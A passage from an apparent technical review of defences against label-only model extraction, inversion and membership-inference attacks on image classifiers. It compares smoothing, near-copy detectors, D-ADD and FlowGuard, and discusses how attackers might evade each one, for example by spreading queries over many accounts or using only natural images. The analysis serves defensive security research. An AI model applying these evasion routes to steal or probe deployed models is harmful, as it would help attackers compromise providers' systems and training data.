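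The attack resisted the defence mostly because of the soft labels it averages from its own substitute model. These labels added 1.45 points without a defence and 12.59 at $\tau=0.9$, and Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to less overfitting to the wrong answers. Recovered scores might help in the same way, but an attacker would have to compute them from labels that the defence has already corrupted.

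The test may understate what adaptive misinformation can do. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained their target models to have low confidence on unrelated images, which makes those images easier to detect. They reported large effects, with the targets losing less than 0.5 points of accuracy. *Black-Box Dissector* doesn't mention this training step.

### One answer for a whole neighbourhood

A defender can also try to make small changes to an input uninformative. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, do this by *randomized smoothing*. The service adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to $N$ copies of each query, labels all of them, and returns the most common label. If the top label has frequency $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, the answer is the same for every input within a distance of

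$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

In practice, the service estimates the frequencies from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

Smoothing with $\sigma=0.05$ cut the success rate of a label-only model inversion attack on a face classifier from 73% to 21%, with the classifier's accuracy at 98.4%. The attack makes small changes to an image and checks whether the label changes, much as a boundary search does. Its success rate was lowest, at 4%, with $\sigma=0.1$, but accuracy had already dropped to 81.6% at $\sigma=0.08$. Smoothing used 100 noisy copies in all these tests, so each answer took 100 runs of the model. Randomly changing labels was a much weaker defense, leaving the attack's success rate at 71% and the classifier's accuracy at 95.4%.

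This suggests that smoothing would hinder methods that rely on very small changes, but it doesn't remove information about distance. If two classes are separated by a flat boundary at distance $d$ from the input, then $p_A = \Phi(d/\sigma)$ and $p_B = 1-p_A$, and the formula gives $R=d$. The smoothed model has the same boundary as the original, so with enough noisy copies per answer, an attacker measures the same distance as before. Smoothing can only hide irregularities in the boundary, such as small pockets of another class near the input.

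Smoothing doesn't stop substitute training. Jin and colleagues ran a label-only extraction attack on a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the substitute's accuracy fell along with the target's. They say the method can't prevent extraction. They didn't test whether it makes recovered scores less accurate.

### Detecting near-copies

The methods for recovering scores leave very different traces in a provider's logs.

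| Method | Near-copies sent per image |
|---|---|
| Label counts under noise or occlusion | Ten to a thousand |
| Boundary distances | About a hundred to many thousands |
| Guided erasing | About one |
| Prototype distances | None |

*Blacklight* (2020) looks for near-copies among queries. It turns random samples of each image into hashes, short codes that it can compare quickly, and checks them against the hashes of all earlier queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses a secret neural network to compare queries and cancels accounts that send too many similar ones. By its estimate, an attacker would need thousands of fake accounts to learn what the network fails to detect.

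Both systems target attacks that search for adversarial examples. Wang's boundary search uses the same kind of queries, so both systems would probably detect it. Occluded copies should also match, but noisy copies would match only if the hash ignores small differences. There appears to be no published test of either system on noise counts, occlusion counts or boundary-distance scores.

The closest evidence comes from *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022), which found that comparing a model's internal outputs identified different views of the same image fairly well. To catch views sent from different accounts, the provider has to compare queries across accounts. The paper also notes that PRADA, a detector that checks whether the distances between one client's queries follow a normal distribution, doesn't generalise to attacks that use only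 natural images. Prototype scoring can work with natural images alone, so a search for near-copies would miss it.

Honest users can trigger these detectors too, for example by sending successive frames of a video. Some label-only attacks also no longer need near-copies. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) infers membership from a single query, where earlier label-only attacks took about 6,000. It uses the attacker's own models to prepare an adversarial version of the input, then checks whether this fools the target, since training examples tend to resist such changes. On a CIFAR-100 target, this identified at least 7 times as many members as earlier attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

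### Detecting unusual accounts

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, judge an account by its recent queries together. Their defence, D-ADD, works as follows:

1. Keep the target's feature vectors for each account's last $N$ queries, usually 64.
2. Group them by predicted class, and compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each group.
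3. Compare these with the mean $\mu_c^*$ and covariance $\Sigma_c^*$ of the training images in that class, weighting each class by its number of queries $n_c$:
$$\sum_c\frac{n_c}{N}\Big(\lVert\mu_c^*-\mu_c\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\big[\Sigma_c^*+\Sigma_c-2(\Sigma_c^*\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\big]\Big)$$
4. If the total is above a threshold, return a random label.

The table shows the results against an attack that received scores and against the label-only generator of Sanyal and colleagues.

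| Dataset | Target without and with D-ADD | Substitute from scores | Substitute from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.27%, 94.27% | 87.11% → 10.29% | 89.01% → 10.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.53%, 74.44% | 49.31% → 5.22% | 68.71% → 1.30% |
| Flowers-17 | 88.82%, 88.82% | 82.35% → 5.88% | 67.05% → 5.67% |

The attacker could not get around the defence by using labels, because the returned labels were unrelated to the images. Prototypes would also fail, because when labels are random, the images grouped under each label have roughly the same average, so every class gets roughly the same score.

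Mei and colleagues found that the target's accuracy hardly changed on ordinary test images. They also tested the detector on honest users whose images differ from the training data, with the threshold set to accept 95% of honest queries. The detector missed under 2% of attack queries for a CIFAR-10 target, and 8–14% for a digit classifier whose honest users sent digits from another source. At that threshold, 5% of honest queries are flagged, which is a high rate for a service that answers flagged queries with random labels. The paper doesn't report how often these users would get a random label at the threshold used in the extraction tests.

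D-ADD assumes that honest queries resemble the training data more than attack queries do, so it has little to detect if all of an attacker's images also resemble that data. An attacker with 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images reached 70.77% by training on those alone, but 25.88% under D-ADD when they were mixed with unrelated images. Spreading queries over many accounts would also leave fewer in each window, though Mei and colleagues didn't test this.

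### Judging each query separately

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of multiple accounts by not using the sender's identity. It trains a *normalizing flow*, a model that gradually transforms data into Gaussian noise and can compute how likely an input is under the training distribution. It then blocks any query whose log-likelihood is below a threshold.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 200 honest queries and 200 each from MAZE and DisGUIDE, two attacks that generate artificial images. The comparison included PRADA and the detector from *FDINet* (2023), which looks for distortions in the target's internal features.

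| Detector | MAZE detected, one client | MAZE detected, 100 clients | DisGUIDE detected, 100 clients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 50.0% | 100% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 17% |

PRADA's failure with 100 clients is unsurprising, since each client sent an average of two attack queries. FlowGuard's weakness is its false alarms. If 1% of a service's queries came from attackers, about 95% of the queries FlowGuard blocked would be from honest users.

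The experiment covers one dataset, one target and one run per condition. Schwarzer and colleagues also warn that an attacker could generate images that the flow assigns a high likelihood, and that flows sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unrelated data than to their training data. They didn't test natural photographs or near-copies. Heavy noise or a large patch might lower an image's likelihood enough for FlowGuard to block it. But prototype scoring adds no queries, so FlowGuard could stop it only by blocking the attacker's original images.
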